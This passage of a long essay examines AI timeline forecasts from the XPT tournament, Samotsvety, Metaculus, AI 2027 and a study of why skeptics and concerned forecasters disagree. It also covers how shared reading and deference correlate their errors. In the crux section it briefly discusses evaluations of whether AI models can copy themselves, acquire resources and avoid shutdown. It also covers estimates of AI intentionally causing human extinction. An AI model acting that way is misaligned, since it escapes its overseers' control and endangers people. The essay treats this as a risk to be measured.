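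Differences in definitions or samples don't explain other contradictions. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Their median probability of growth above 15% was 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. If every superforecaster had given the later deadline at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the median couldn't have fallen, so some must have contradicted themselves. The contradiction was larger among the AI experts, whose medians for the same two deadlines were 15% and 5%.

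The gap between the superforecasters' 13% and the 42% implied by their tournament answers is larger than the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on either question, so the choice of question mattered at least as much as the choice of group. Quoting either the superforecasters' 2060 or their 13% by 2070 would be correct, but the two figures give quite different impressions of their views.

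The organisers also worked out timelines indirectly, by using participants' forecasts as inputs for two of the network's models. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* matches tournament questions about computing prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms to three of the inputs in Cotra's report, and leaves her estimate of how much computation training requires unchanged. With the superforecasters' figures, the chance that someone can afford the necessary computation by 2050 drops from about 46% to about 20%, and Hadshar puts the median for transformative AI at about 2080. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* does the same with a model from Epoch AI:

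| Input or result | Epoch AI's own figures | XPT experts | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on training | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

Epoch AI's model can therefore give dates 29 years apart, depending on who supplies the inputs. The 2065 and 2080 dates are not really outsiders' timelines, because the superforecasters supplied only a few numbers and the network supplied the structure and the remaining assumptions. When asked directly in the questionnaire, superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070, compared with about 35% from Cotra's model with their inputs. Either they did not accept the model, or they did not think that such AI would raise growth above 15%.

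### What the teams had read

Each team summarised its members' arguments in a written rationale. Hadshar quotes from nine teams' rationales, which show that the network's forecasts had reached the superforecasters.

In its rationale for the Bostrom question, one team noted that Cotra had recently moved to earlier dates, that the Metaculus date for AGI had fallen by 15 years to 2042, and that AI Impacts' latest survey had a median of 2059. It also cited Karnofsky's probabilities, calling them "very thoughtful numbers" because his summary uses several different approaches. Two of those approaches were Cotra's report and an earlier round of the same survey, so the team's four sources overlapped heavily. Giving each source equal weight would have counted Cotra and the survey twice. On the date of advanced AI, the same team wrote that without strong arguments to the contrary "it may be wise to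 defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question at length, and named Cotra, the Metaculus community and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

Other teams cited the network's work to disagree with it. One pointed out that the biological anchors method assumes that no further bottlenecks will appear. Members of another did not want to give much weight to Yudkowsky, whom they considered overconfident and often wrong. A third argued that Metaculus is too optimistic about technology, citing an analysis from the network's own website, the EA Forum. Teams also used material from outside the network, such as the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that deep learning researchers are overconfident.

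By the end of the tournament the teams were mixed, so experts may have contributed some of these references, but their superforecaster teammates could still read them. The organisers also supplied background notes on AI risk, which listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One participant suspected that many people had treated Ord's and Carlsmith's figures of around 10% as the extreme opinion and hadn't wanted to go higher.

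The superforecasters' median of 2060 may have been influenced by this reading. Karnofsky gave a 50% chance by 2060, and the survey's median was 2059. The targets were different and the match could be a coincidence, but a forecaster with no strong view could easily have settled on a year at or near those in two familiar sources.

### Disagreement after reading the same arguments

The tournament's outsiders knew what the network's members thought, so they were not strictly independent of it. This could make their disagreement stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how they used that information.

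Suppose a forecaster in the network estimates 2046, and an equally skilled outsider with independent evidence estimates 2060. If the outsider has never heard of the network, the best combined estimate is the average, 2053.

Now suppose the outsider has read the network's work and given it proper weight. To arrive at 2060, the outsider must have had evidence that pointed to 2074 and then moved halfway toward the network forecaster's 2046. The best combined estimate is now 2060, because that date already reflects everything the network forecaster knew. Averaging 2060 with 2046 would produce 2053 and give the network forecaster three-quarters of the weight instead of half.

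If the outsider read the network's work but dismissed it without considering it, their estimate of 2060 rests only on their own evidence, and the best combined estimate is again 2053.

The two forecasters have the same total evidence in all three cases, whether or not one has read the other. The cases differ in how much the second forecast already reflects the first. An informed outsider who still disagrees after careful thought should change a reader's estimate more than an uninformed one who names the same date. The informed outsider's disagreement is also evidence about the arguments, because a capable person has examined them and not found them convincing. Uninformed disagreement doesn't provide that evidence, since the outsider might have changed their mind after reading Cotra's report for ten minutes.

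The superforecasters seem to have done some of each. Many of their reasons for later dates were replies to the case for early ones. They noted that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years, that larger models might stop improving without new breakthroughs, and that most human activity leaves no data to train on. One team compared AI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work. The team that had listed the four sources also considered Metaculus's date of 2043 for a harder version of AGI, and concluded that Metaculus users were underestimating how hard it is to combine several abilities in one system.

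Some other reasons had little to do with the speed of AI progress. Two teams doubted that anyone would bother to build or test a system with exactly the four abilities in the question, particularly playing the Atari game. Another considered that humanity might go extinct first. These concerns push back the date of "advanced AI", but a reader who wants to know when AI will be able to do most work should discount them.

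There is also evidence that some superforecasters dismissed the experts' arguments. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster who replied that this was only one random philosopher's opinion. That is a fair objection to deferring to Ord, but it doesn't address his arguments. A superforecaster who expected faster progress than most recalled that many of the others saw recent advances as another round of hype, and that it was hard to get them to look closely enough to see why someone might disagree. With 59 questions to discuss in a few months, few participants can have worked through a report as long as Cotra's.

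The superforecasters had probably seen the network's conclusions more often than they had examined its models. Their date of 2060 therefore reflects some, but not all, of the network's evidence. Under the example's assumptions, the best combined date would be between 2053 and 2060. The assumption of equal skill favours the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later found that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

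### Whether network ties explain the gap

The tournament can't show that belonging to the network caused the 14-year gap between the two groups, mainly because many of the experts with ties to effective altruism probably also worked on existential risk. Of the experts, 42% had such ties and 44% worked on existential risk. If those experts gave earlier dates, they may have absorbed them from their friends, or they may have known more.

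Technical knowledge of AI does not seem to explain why the experts' forecasts differed from the superforecasters'. The 23 or 24 experts who gave a date for advanced AI had a median of 2046, and so did the nine AI experts among them. The other 15 or so, who specialised in fields such as nuclear weapons and biology, must also have had a median close to 2046. In the questionnaire, the AI experts were even slightly less confident of AGI by 2070 than the experts as a whole. A more plausible explanation is something that experts on several different dangers shared, such as ties to the network or the concern about humanity's future that led them to these jobs.

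In the summer of 2022, the conference authors' median was also 2060, but for machines that outperform people at every task, a much harder target than the tournament's four tests. The superforecasters thus expected slower progress than these AI researchers, most of whom had no known ties to the network. If ties were the whole explanation, the two groups of outsiders should have agreed. Familiarity with AI probably matters too, or else superforecasters generally tend to expect less change.

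Either explanation rests on the answers of only five AI experts, the number who answered the Bostrom question. Even if they had been a random sample of all AI experts, there would be a 6% chance that the true median lay outside the range of their answers, because that is how often all five would fall on the same side of the median. The standard deviation of their answers roughly tripled during the tournament, which one person changing their answer can cause in a group this small.

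The organisers asked the question about growth above 15% by 2100 twice, and the results show how misleading a sample of five can be. In the tournament, five AI experts had a median of 25%, about nine times the superforecasters' 2.75%. In the questionnaire, 23 AI experts had a median of 5%, against 3% for the superforecasters. Karger used the 25% in the interview as an example of especially strong disagreement between the groups, but most of that disagreement disappears in the larger sample.

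The superforecasters outnumbered the AI experts, but their some 30 forecasts were not independent either. As they worked together, the standard deviation of their answers fell by 38% for the date of advanced AI and by 42% for the Bostrom question. This convergence may well have improved their median, since teamwork made forecasters more accurate in the Good Judgment Project. But it also means that their larger number does not justify giving them three or six times as much weight as the AI experts.

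Dropout is another common objection. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger considered this a serious problem for measuring how people changed their minds but not for the final numbers, since those who stayed barely changed their forecasts. Only about 39 experts can have finished the tournament, but 59 answered the AGI question in the later questionnaire, so at least 20 of them had dropped out. With them included, the AI experts' probability of AGI was about one and a half times the superforecasters', whereas on the Bostrom question for 2050 it had been more than twice as high. The two questions are too different for this comparison to be conclusive, but it gives no sign that dropout had hidden a larger gap.

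Some of those who stayed tried harder than others. Karger read along during the tournament and found some of the discussions excellent, while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Participants recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. A few absurd answers usually have little effect on a median. Many plausible numbers put down without much thought can shift it more, and the people who give them are also the most likely to borrow them from somebody else.

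The selection of participants could have distorted the gap in either direction. One person wrote that the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, and another suspected the standards had been loose. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and Karger suspected some of the most worried experts had been too busy to take part. If people's timelines follow their level of concern, both kinds of absence would make the measured gap too small. But the experts who volunteered for months of forecasting may have been unusually open to unconventional ideas, which would make the gap too large.

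*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views on the risks in their paired conversations. For timelines, a more direct test of the network's influence would compare AI experts who had attended an effective altruism meetup with equally experienced ones who had not. The XPT asked participants about attendance, but only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI. If the overall attendance rate of 42% applied to them, the test would compare about four people with five.

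## Skilled forecasters close to the network: Samotsvety, Metaculus and AI 2027

In the XPT, the experts were much more likely to have ties to effective altruism, and the superforecasters had the proven forecasting records, so it is hard to tell how much the ties and forecasting skill each affected their timelines. Half the members of Samotsvety, a small forecasting team, are superforecasters, and many are close to the network. The team gave AGI by 2030 about 30 times the probability that the XPT's superforecasters did. If forecasting skill alone determined people's AI timelines, the two groups should have roughly agreed.

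### Samotsvety's record and ties

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety on INFER, a forecasting site, and won its team competition in 2020 and 2021. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists their 2021 relative score as −3.259 (lower is better), compared with −0.889 for the second-best team and −0.267 for the site's professional forecasters. The page profiles 16 members, eight of them superforecasters. Twelve profiles include a Brier score (the average squared error of a person's probabilities) from the public site Good Judgment Open. These scores are 18% to 37% below the medians listed beside them. Most of this record comes from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within a year, so it has the same limitation as the superforecasters' record.

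Samotsvety's ties to the network are just as well documented. Samotsvety (2022), a set of AI forecasts that Lifland published that September, explains that some members joined through social connections, which left the group "a bit more EA-skewed" than it would otherwise have been. Six of the 11 participants had been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining, and several of the other five became more involved afterwards. Three of the questions came from the FTX Foundation, then a large effective altruist funder. Most members had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report on the risks of power-seeking AI, and the team discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Carlsmith also wrote Open Philanthropy's study of the brain.

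Some members also worked for organisations that publish other timelines. Molly Hickman was a data analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute and helped analyse the XPT data that Hadshar reported. Juan Cambeiro was an analyst for Metaculus.

### 31% against 1%

Epoch AI asked the team for an updated forecast in January 2023. Samotsvety (2023) gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. These are averages of eight members' answers, which ranged from 20% to 40% for 2030. The members' median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. The XPT's superforecasters had a median of 1% for 2030, so the lowest Samotsvety answer was 20 times as high.

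The two figures refer to different events. Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. The judges try to expose the AI, and it passes if at least half of them rate it more human than at least a third of the human participants. The superforecasters' 1% was the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, which also depends on his standards and his willingness to announce a verdict. But Samotsvety's test isn't obviously easier to meet, since the team conceded that people might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become extremely valuable.

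The XPT's question about "advanced AI" is a closer match, because it required passing an adversarial Turing test along with three other abilities. The superforecasters' 90% range for its arrival began in 2035, so a typical superforecaster gave it about a 5% chance by then and less by 2030. Different definitions therefore explain only part of the difference between 1% and 31%.

The team's September forecast allows an even better comparison, because it used the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI, which was almost the same as the one in the XPT's later questionnaire. Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, while the superforecasters gave it 13% by 2070, a deadline almost three decades later. ChatGPT's release can't explain this difference, because Samotsvety answered before it.

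### What might explain the gap

Lifland worried that readers would suspect in-group bias, so he calculated a separate result for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. They gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years, compared with 32% for the whole group. If the group's figure were a simple average of its members' probabilities, the other six would have averaged about 37%. For 2100, the five gave a higher chance than the whole group, at 77% compared with 73%.

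So earlier ties were associated with somewhat shorter timelines, but the five still gave AGI by 2042 twice the probability that the XPT's superforecasters gave it by 2070. Ties from before they joined can't explain most of the gap. The evidence is thin, because Lifland dropped the highest and lowest of the five answers and combined only the other three. We can also learn little from it about what happened after they joined, when they read the same report and argued with the same teammates.

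Time spent on the subject is a plausible explanation. XPT participants had up to 59 questions to discuss in a few months, whereas Samotsvety spent several meetings on a single report about AI. The team's probability of AGI by late 2042 also rose as it kept working, from 32% in September to about 50% in January (interpolated from its January figures). Samotsvety attributed the rise to further thought, experience with the latest AI systems and news such as Microsoft's talks about investing more in OpenAI. The change of definition may also account for some of it.

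Technical knowledge is a weaker explanation. About five members had some expertise in AI, but the example Lifland gave was undergraduate research on model robustness, followed by a job applying AI to reasoning. In the XPT, AI specialists gave similar dates to experts on other risks.

The last two explanations, selection by interest and common reading, are hard to separate. Samotsvety warned that members who already considered AI important might have been more likely to take part. Those who did the reading had chosen to do it, so their early dates could come from what they read or from the interest that led them to read it. Not all of the reading favoured early dates. Some members gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors, the method of Davidson's report, which gave only an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

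Lifland treated familiarity with this literature as a reason to trust a forecaster. He said he gave most weight to people like Cotra and Carlsmith, then to Samotsvety, then to superforecasters. He gave little weight to Metaculus, partly because he guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. People who have studied a question may well be more accurate, but a reader who trusts only those who have studied the same few reports is relying on forecasters whose errors are more correlated.

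Epoch AI's staff reviewed timelines and rated Samotsvety's the best forecast based on judgment, Cotra's report the best model built on the details of AI, and Davidson's the best model that ignores those details. The methods differ, but some of Samotsvety's forecasters were already using Davidson's approach, and Davidson had borrowed numbers from Cotra.

### Sempere's dissent

Sempere, one of Samotsvety's founders, wrote a 2023 essay on why very high estimates of AI risk made him uneasy. Most of it concerns catastrophe rather than dates, but he wrote that the same doubts made him less certain that AGI would come soon. He gave about a 40% chance that building advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070. All eight forecasts in Samotsvety's January update gave a higher probability of AGI by 2050, though the definitions differ.

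His main worry was selection among arguments. A small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing arguments about the dangers of AGI, and no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments. A teammate he quoted compared this to Christian apologetics. People who find the case absurd when they first hear it move on, so nobody spends years strengthening their objections, and a fair-minded newcomer finds that one side has an answer to everything.

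If this is right, even a hundred readers who didn't defer to anyone could be wrong in the same direction, because they would all have read the same lopsided collection.

Sempere also described social pressure. He noticed that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area often made people more worried about AI, and suspected that leaders there treated short timelines and high risk as the rational position. He had taken part in a rationality camp for teenagers, and thought that removing people from their normal lives for long periods made them more receptive to strange ideas, true or false. These are one person's observations, and he admitted that he was partly reacting to views from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still held.

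A MIRI employee replied that a correct conclusion would also have many arguments in its favor. The employee added that machine learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on AI risk, and have financial and social reasons to argue that their field is safe. The employee also said that MIRI began by trying to speed up AI, and that Peter Thiel, an early major donor, withdrew after deciding that MIRI had become too gloomy.

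The reply answers the suggestion that all the incentives favour alarm well, but it is less convincing on Sempere's narrower point because, as it acknowledged, researchers with a reason to disagree may just ignore the subject. On timelines, two other facts count against him. Samotsvety discussed how much to worry about such selection effects before its January forecast, and still raised its probabilities. Progress since then has also been faster than most forecasters expected, which would be surprising if one-sided arguments had made the network's dates far too early.

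### The Metaculus crowd

About 1,900 people have made forecasts on Metaculus's main AGI question, but there seems to be no good breakdown of who they are. Some of them have ties to the groups above. Lifland came second in one of the site's tournaments, and Samotsvety recruited some of its members there.

Metaculus users don't forecast in isolation either. An early 2025 copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows the community's median and quartiles right next to where users enter their own prediction, so somebody with no firm view can enter something close to the crowd's answer. Some users don't take the exercise very seriously. On the page for the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), 22 people had voted for a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna as a key factor in the forecast.

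The stronger question requires robotic skills, and the weaker one doesn't. Their medians have moved as follows:

| When | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| Early 2025 | | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Earlier in 2026 | June 2028 | |
| Latest 2026 reading found | September 2027 | November 2030 |

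The weak AGI figures for 2020 and July 2023 come from The Decoder, a technology news site. The latest figures come from Metaculus and date from after mid-May 2026. The middle half of the crowd's distribution for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog gave Metaculus's AGI median as February 2033 on 4 September. Either the crowd's median moved by more than two years within a few months, or the commenter was looking at a different question.

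In late 2022 and early 2023, three of the network's forecasts fell within a year of each other, although they were for different things. Cotra's new median was 2040 for transformative AI, Metaculus's was 2040 for a general AI with robotic skills, and Samotsvety's was 2041 for an AI that passes a Turing test. If the three had reached their dates separately, there would be no particular reason for the dates to be so close. It may be a coincidence, or some forecasters may have used a familiar date without adjusting it for what they were forecasting.

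### From Samotsvety to *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate first programming and then AI research. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, was the lead author, and Lifland was a co-author. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents Lifland as the top-ranked forecaster on INFER, by then a RAND project, and directs readers to his forecasting team, Samotsvety, whose record thus lent credibility to the scenario as well.

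On *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. The year in the title was not a median they all shared. For the forecast published alongside the scenario, the authors also consulted three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030 and the FutureSearch group's was 2033, both later than in the scenario. The FutureSearch forecasters were a useful check on the dates, but they answered a question the authors had written.

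Since then, the forecasters have tended to change direction together. FutureSearch tracked their published dates and found that Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, all moved their dates later during 2025. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may only have been reacting to the same news, but if so, five forecasters shortening their timelines in the same month may reflect only one new piece of evidence.

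A reader's comment on the August 2026 update quotes Kokotajlo's latest numbers. His median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was November 2028. He gave it a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, down from 25%, and his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028.

In the same update, Lifland and colleagues acknowledge some deference. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that AI's speed-up of their coding had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. After adjustments, this implied that the extra speed was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and to Ryan, almost certainly Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In this method, the automated coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20 times. Starting from 4 times, that takes about 10 months at the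 faster rate and 13 at the slower one, so his deference delays the predicted arrival by less than four months.

The influence probably runs in both directions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. Their estimates still differ. One reader of the August update complained that Kokotajlo and Lifland kept publishing different forecasts and asked why they couldn't persuade each other. Their continued disagreement suggests some independence, although they could still share an error about the surveys or trends they both use.

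### Five groups in Todd's review

Summaries often present these forecasts side by side. One of the clearest is Todd's 2025 review for 80,000 Hours, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which compares the years by which five groups each see a 25% chance of AGI.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 |
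| Metaculus | January 2025 | 2027 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 |

Todd notes that company leaders have a reason to hype their products, that researchers gave inconsistent answers, and that the people who forecast AI on Metaculus and in Samotsvety appear unusually interested in it. He concludes that none of the forecasts is especially reliable and that expert opinion neither establishes nor rules out AGI before 2030. The table supports this modest conclusion.

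The rows are hard to compare because they use different definitions. Metaculus required robotic skills, the XPT superforecasters had an Atari game instead, and Samotsvety used only a Turing test, though Todd lists all three as using the same definition. His figure for Samotsvety, 28% by 2030, also differs from the team's own 31%. It matches a recalculation by Atkinson, who fitted a curve to each member's answers for Epoch AI's review and got a median of 2043.

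The groups overlap. Samotsvety based its definition on a Metaculus question and shared members with the site. Half of Samotsvety's members were superforecasters, and XPT teams had cited Metaculus's dates in their reasoning. Todd mentions Lifland's work on *AI 2027* in the section on Samotsvety. Company leaders' predictions also reach Metaculus forecasters. In October 2025, the site displayed a news story about Sam Altman's timeline for an AI researcher on the page of its weak AGI question.

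Suppose all five groups are equally accurate, the errors of Metaculus and Samotsvety have a correlation of 0.8, and those of every other pair have a correlation of 0.3. With the best possible weights, the five would count as about 2.1 independent groups, or about 1.6 if the other pairs' correlation were 0.5. These correlations are guesses, but it is more reasonable to count the groups as two independent sources than as five.

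The XPT superforecasters probably add the most independent information, and they also change the average the most. The five groups' dates average 2032 with them and 2028 or 2029 without them. In a forum reply under *The case for AGI by 2030*, a commenter who appears to be Todd gives their estimates little weight because they came before ChatGPT, included badly wrong forecasts about computing power, and came from people who didn't seem to know much about AI. Those are fair reasons to doubt the estimates, but three of the other four groups consist of people who build AI or choose to spend their time forecasting it, and the fourth, the researchers, last gave dates in 2023.

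## Why debate did not bring the two sides together

Superforecasters and experts in the XPT discussed the risks for months, but neither side materially changed the other's view. If they had disagreed only because they knew different things, the discussion should have brought their forecasts closer together. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a strict version of this idea. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, rational people who start from the same probabilities must end up agreeing once their current probabilities, and their rationality, are common knowledge. At least one of these conditions must have failed in the XPT. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to find out why the disagreement had persisted.

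### Eight weeks on one question

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had taken part in the XPT, where they gave AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and stood out for their reasoning. The researchers looked for the 11 "concerned" participants first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of the concerned group also had good public records on short-range questions, so forecasting skill alone did not separate the groups.

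This selection made the gap much wider than in the XPT, where the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. In 2023 the starting medians were 25% and 0.10%. Those figures were for "existential catastrophe", a slightly broader outcome that also included a collapse lasting at least a million years.

Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The skeptics also read Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended, and most of them questioned AI risk specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic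 spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

After eight weeks, the skeptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the concerned participants' was 20%. The two groups had moved slightly closer, but little of that change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out that March. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

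### Disagreement about dates and about harm

Both groups thought "powerful AI" would probably arrive by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If all the risk comes from such AI, the chance of catastrophe once it arrives is about 0.13% for the skeptics (0.12/0.90) and 23% for the concerned group (20/0.88), so adjusting for its arrival does not narrow the gap. However, someone who expects powerful AI around 2035 could give the same probability for 2100 as someone who expects it around 2070.

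The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never". The median chance of world economic growth above 15% in at least one year by 2070 was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. The highest estimate from a skeptic was below the lowest from the concerned group.

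The skeptics expected slower progress than the concerned group on some tasks but not others. For 2030, they gave higher probabilities on a coding milestone (70% against 65%) and on AI solving new mathematics problems (20% against 10%), but lower probabilities on robotics (5% against 20%) and on AI that writes and deploys better AI software without being asked (2% against 10%). Many thought that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

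One forum exchange shows how hard such questions were to settle. Kim, a skeptic (the names are pseudonyms), argued that books, trucks and computer chips had helped people make more books, trucks and chips without causing explosive growth. Kim added that AI companies could already hire many more researchers but chose not to because of the cost. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that good researchers are scarce and slow to train, whereas AI researchers would cost "pennies on the dollar". Kim answered that Google had plenty of money to hire more people and evidently did not think it worthwhile. Neither could show the other direct evidence, because they were arguing about how an economy would respond to something that did not exist yet.

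The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a collapse in human well-being.

| Median chance of at least one such outcome | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The skeptics' medians do not add up, but medians don't have to.) The gap is about 27 percentage points before 2100 but only 10 over the whole thousand years, so timing accounts for roughly three-fifths of this disagreement. Karger similarly said, in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, that both groups were worried but disagreed strongly about timing.

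That is less true of extinction. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.02%. Many skeptics doubted that AI would develop goals that required killing everyone, or that it could reach people in remote places. Some also thought there was too little time before 2100, and one said their view would be "substantially different" for the following centuries. The thousand-year question combines extinction with lesser harms, so the answers can't show whether the skeptics expected extinction later or not at all.

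### Questions that might change their minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and tested the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild".

Rosenberg and colleagues worked through its effect on a typical pair of participants. Blake, a skeptic, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% while Blake hardly moved, and the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19.2. Blake and Yael's combined probability that evaluators would find the abilities was 22%, so the expected gap is

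0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

which is only about one point smaller than before.

The expected change is small partly because of arithmetic. Consistent forecasters can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction, because if they did, they should already have changed their forecasts. With Yael's 31.5% probability for the crux, the expected gap doesn't change at all. The one-point change comes entirely from using Blake's lower probability of 15%. A small expected change therefore doesn't mean that the answer would be unimportant. The median skeptic, for example, said that a positive finding would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but thought there was only a 1% chance of one.

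For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The median skeptic would raise their forecast to 1% if superforecasters came to see at least a 5% risk of extinction from AI. The median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, and raise it to 32% otherwise. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecasts either way. One of them explained that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

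Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence than that they were promising to defer to those people. But if each group trusts mainly its own experts, its members will tend to change their minds together, so counting each change as separate evidence would overstate the amount of evidence.

### Fatigue and misunderstanding

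Some XPT participants blamed the tournament's format. Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who had found it hard to get others to look closely at recent AI progress, recalled that the discussions lasted nearly three months but were mostly no longer useful after a couple of weeks. McCluskey thought that 59 questions had spread the debate too thinly and would have preferred to focus on a few, such as when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. McCluskey's main success was with someone who considered it a mystery how AI could ever understand causality but reconsidered after being pointed to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Another participant, Damien Laird, noticed that people wrote fewer comments as the tournament went on.

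These are good reasons to doubt that the XPT was a fair test of debate, but they cannot explain the 2023 result, because that study had one main question, moderators and far more time per person. Karger said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that there was no evidence that even 1,000 hours would have led to agreement.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem either. In a closing survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched the other group's own account. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

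Scholars with opposing theories also often fail to agree when they work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The two sides of the AI debate may therefore have failed to converge for reasons that have little to do with AI.

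### Searching for confirming evidence

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation in their 2025 paper on the XPT. They argue that the lack of convergence is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to support what they already believed than if they were methodically weighing clues about the distant future. People have less reason to look for mistakes in a forecast about 2100 than in one about next year, because a bad forecast about 2100 will probably never embarrass them.

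In support of this, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. This fits their explanation, but a careful forecaster could show the same pattern. Anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people, perhaps in the 2040s, should give a low risk for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

It is harder to explain away their other finding, that the same people overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk even though the tournament paid them to predict those forecasts accurately. People who talk mostly to others who share their worries could easily make this mistake. Rosenberg and colleagues quote McCluskey admitting to something like it. After so much time on LessWrong, McCluskey had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and was unprepared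 to argue with them. People who overestimate how many others agree with them will also think their view has more independent support than it does.

### Different starting assumptions

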